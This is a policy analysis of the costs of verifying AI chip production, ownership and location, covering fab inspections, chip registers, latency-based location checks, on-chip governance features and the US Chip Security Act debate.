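Inspectors at a fabrication plant would want to know how many AI chips it made and where they went. They could use the same arithmetic as a nuclear stocktake. Suppose a plant processes 1,000 wafers with room for 60 large chips on each, and 45,000 of the 60,000 chips pass their tests. The plant would have to account for the 15,000 rejects as well as the finished chips, because makers can sell some partly working chips as slower models.

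Chip plants already track wafers electronically to find faults, so most of the extra work would be reformatting existing records. Other companies often test the chips and package them with memory, so inspectors would need matching records from those sites too.

Site visits would cost little per chip. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fewer than two dozen plants made chips with features smaller than 14 nanometers in 2023. If 24 plants each hosted an inspector around the clock, escorted by one employee, the escorts would cost about $14 million a year at the $67.82 hourly rate used earlier. That is $1.43 per chip, assuming production of 10 million AI chips a year.

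Stopping production would be far more expensive. A plant that finishes 50,000 wafers a month and charges $18,000 for each takes in about $30 million a day. But inspectors can check records and count finished chips while the plant runs.

Secrets might be harder to protect at a chip plant than at a data center, because a contract manufacturer often makes chips for rival designers. An inspector who counted the chips made for each customer would learn that customer's sales plans. Code names for customers would help, but if the plant also makes phone processors, inspectors might need to examine wafers made for companies with no AI business to confirm that they held no undeclared AI chips.

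A treaty could also close plants instead of limiting what they make. Satellite images and electricity records could then show whether a plant was idle, so verification itself would cost the operator almost nothing.

### Registers of sales and transfers

A register would give each chip an identity and record who owned it from production to scrapping. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

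The cost of registering chips depends mostly on whether they are registered individually or in batches. If each chip took five minutes, registering all 20 million would take 1.7 million hours and cost $113 million, or $5.65 per chip. If makers instead filed one list for every 1,000 chips and each list took an hour, the total would be $1.4 million, or 7 cents per chip. The second method seems more realistic because makers already use serial numbers for warranties.

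Resale would add a recurring cost for owners. Suppose owners resell a tenth of the chips each year, and the buyer and seller each spend half an hour reporting each sale. The reports would cost $2.7 million a year if the chips are sold in lots of 50, or $27 million if they are sold in lots of five.

The closest official estimate is for the Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require exporters to be able to show where their AI chips are. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that BIS, which enforces export controls, would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. It does not estimate what exporters would spend. Exporters already need a license that BIS may refuse, so the office does not count new conditions on that license as a mandate on business.

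The office does count the bill's requirement that companies without a license answer BIS's questions about their chips. It expects that these companies already have the information and would together spend less than $214 million a year. The $214 million is the legal threshold for a costly mandate, not a forecast, so the actual cost could be a small fraction of it.

Some owners will soon have much of the data for a register anyway. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a BIS rule, in effect since November 19, that requires overseas data centers to get a license to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. That is roughly 760 H100s on the scale in earlier US chip rules. Nvidia also reportedly asks "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out its chips, for customer lists before it allocates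 chips to them. A treaty register would not need those lists, which are more sensitive than a count of chips.

### Location checks

A location check measures how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and "landmark" servers in known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply to a server shows that the chip is near that server.

The best-known cost estimate comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It says a software system with several dozen landmarks would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A later, unsigned paper with the same title cites experiments that used 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States, and suggests renting servers to save money. If each server cost $100 a month, 50 would cost $60,000 a year and 500 would cost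 $600,000. The larger network would exceed the IAPS estimate within two years, but it would cost 3 cents per chip annually.

Owners' staff time would probably cost more than the servers. Firewalls normally block the signals, so each site would have to change its network settings and check that the change is safe. If that took 100 hours at each of 1,000 sites, the one-time cost would be $6.8 million.

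False alarms would cost money every year. If the system checked 20 million chips daily and one check in 100,000 wrongly suggested that a chip had moved, owners would have to explain 200 alarms a day. At an hour per alarm, the explanations would cost about $5 million a year. The unsigned paper recommends flagging a chip only after suspicious readings persist for hours or days, which should prevent many of these alarms.

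Nvidia already has software that does much of this. The Decoder, citing Reuters, described it as optional for customers and said it uses security features already in the chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system, called Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is a small share of the chips Nvidia had shipped by October 2025, which included 4 million of the H100's generation and 3 million of the B200's, according to figures that Epoch AI cites.

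Nvidia provides the software free, so it bears the development cost, which it does not appear to have published. Owners still have to install the software and decide whether to trust it.

### Features built into the chip

Some proposals would have the chip count its own computations, or stop working unless someone renewed its license. One design in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds 10,000 security blocks to a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use up to 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. If the processor cost $300 to manufacture, 0.5% more silicon would add about $1.50. The paper describes the transistor budget as tight because the blocks would also need protective circuits, but four times as much silicon would add only about $6.

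Design work would cost more. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. It gives no price. If development occupied 100 engineers, each costing $400,000 a year, it would cost $60 million to $160 million.

| Chips sold with the feature | Design cost per chip |
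|---|---|
| 10 million | $6–16 |
| 1 million | $60–160 |
| 200,000 | $300–800 |

Small designers would therefore have the strongest reason to object. A shared design would help them, and researchers have suggested using open-source security processors. Each company would still have to fit the design into its own chips, test it and supply updates for years.

Lost performance could cost more than all of this. One type of design puts a guard processor between the AI chip and everything it communicates with, and published research has not established how much this would slow the chip. Epoch AI gives the H100's price as $34,000, so a 1% loss of performance would be worth $340 per chip, or $340 million per million chips. Either the buyer would get less computing for its money or the designer would have to charge less. Adapting the performance counters already in the H100 would be the cheapest approach,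 but it would give inspectors weaker evidence.

### New chips or old ones?

Adding features to new chips is easier than adding them to chips already sold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a treaty could ensure every new chip has a feature by using the few plants in the supply chain. To retrofit old chips, governments would first have to find them, partly through owners' reports of what they have.

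Software can be added to old chips cheaply if their owners cooperate, as Nvidia's tool shows. Adding hardware would cost more. If all 20 million chips sit in servers of eight, and each server needs the $500 device assumed earlier for data centers, the devices would cost $1.25 billion. Taking every chip out of service for an hour would cost another $55 million at the H100 rental price of $2.74 an hour.

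Waiting would reduce the bill. Suppose the old chips retire evenly over five years while makers ship 10 million equipped chips a year.

| Years after equipped chips go on sale | Old chips still in use | Equipped chips | Share of chips equipped | Cost of devices for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 0 | 0% | $1.25 billion |
| 2 | 12 million | 20 million | 63% | $750 million |
| 4 | 4 million | 40 million | 91% | $250 million |

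The equipped share of computing power would probably be even higher, because newer chips are faster. But the table starts when the first equipped chips go on sale, which could be four years after designers begin work. Governments that wanted a treaty to work sooner would have to pay for retrofits or rely on software and visits.

A chip designer that leaves out something needed for verification can add it to the next generation. The omission is therefore a smaller problem than at a nuclear plant, where an operator may lack a cable route for decades.

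### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Chips are easier to count than loose nuclear material such as uranium powder. A chip is a single object with a serial number, much like a fuel assembly at a reactor. If a company declares 10,000 chips and inspectors find 9,990, measurement error cannot explain the missing ten.

AI chips differ from nuclear material mainly in how many owners they have. Only 256 American nuclear operators are eligible for IAEA safeguards, but thousands of companies, universities and laboratories own AI chips. Suppose 200 large owners hold 18 million chips and 40,000 small owners hold the other 2 million, an average of 50 each. The table assumes that a large owner spends as much time on its records as a nuclear operator selected for safeguards, and that a small owner spends as much as a small holder of nuclear material in the US Caribbean territories.

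| Owners | Chips held | Hours per owner each year | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 large | 18 million | 792 | $10.7 million |
| 40,000 small | 2 million | 8 | $21.7 million |

The small owners have a tenth of the chips but pay two-thirds of the cost. A chip treaty could set a threshold below which owners report less, as Britain's nuclear rules do, but inspectors would lose track of more chips each time a large owner sold old ones in small lots.

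Chips also go out of use quickly. If 4 million are retired each year, someone has to record that they were scrapped, and inspectors may want to see some of them destroyed. A register would show only where the chips are. Enriching uranium to weapons grade changes the material, but an AI chip looks the same whatever it computes, so inspectors would still have to check the work data centers do.

### What the industry has said about American location rules

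The Chip Security Act is the closest real test of how the industry responds to such requirements. It is an export control, so one government sets conditions on sales abroad and enforces them itself, without inspections by an international body. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that location checks could begin this way and later support international agreements.

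Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers were moving to add three export-control measures to the annual defense bill. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the chip bills on December 3, giving them the last approval they needed to join the defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of December 4, Congress had not released the final text, and the bill was not yet law.

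The cost of the Chip Security Act depends on which verification methods the Commerce Department chooses. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), lets the department choose among several, including periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the other main options as written statements from companies and location signals from the chips. A written statement might take a few hours, while counting chips at every foreign site would require travel and escorts.

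The text has become less demanding for industry. A July 2025 redraft from the U.S. House of Representatives required chips to be "secured by" a mechanism instead of "outfitted with" one, which seems to allow measures outside the chip. It also gave the department a year, instead of 180 days, to begin requiring license holders to report diverted chips. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft excluded consumer hardware and left more invasive features, such as slowing a chip down remotely, for later study. These changes do not prove that industry lobbying caused them.

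The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, still opposed the bill. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) called the security features "complex, costly, and unproven" and warned that they could damage trust in American chips. In July 2025 the association and six other trade groups had asked Congress to let the government's standards institute test the technology first. They pointed out that some data centers have little or no internet connection, so a location signal could not reach them. The cheap software method would not cover such sites, which might need visits instead.

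Sponsors replied that the technology already existed. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so this is only Foster's account, but it fits with the location software Nvidia had already built. Neither side appears to have published an estimate of what the bill would cost a chip maker.

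The industry was also divided. Six companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill, arguing that verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Other supporters stressed smuggling, including the advocacy group FDD Action in its endorsement, *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

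Nvidia's best-documented lobbying concerned sales rather than verification. In 2025 it helped remove the GAIN AI Act from that year's defense bill. The act would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, a supporter of the act, told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) had also objected in a letter to congressional leaders. Sales restrictions can cost a chip maker far more than tracking. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China in its latest quarter from less advanced chips alone, enough to pay for the 500 landmark servers for 4,000 years.

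On November 30, three days before the hearing, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A company that expects a tracking law has good reason to get its customers using its own system first. The decision also suggests that Nvidia thinks those customers can bear the cost.

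The cost of losing buyers' trust may be the hardest to estimate. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that companies have commercial reasons to verify chip locations, but that a government mandate would make foreign buyers suspect American control of their equipment. If buyers of 100,000 chips at $34,000 each chose another country's product, American makers would lose $3.4 billion in sales. A treaty that applied the same checks to every country's chips would give buyers less reason for this suspicion. But it could also bring foreign inspectors into fabrication plants, which the Chip Security Act would not do. Chip makers have had little reason so far to say publicly how they would respond to such inspections.
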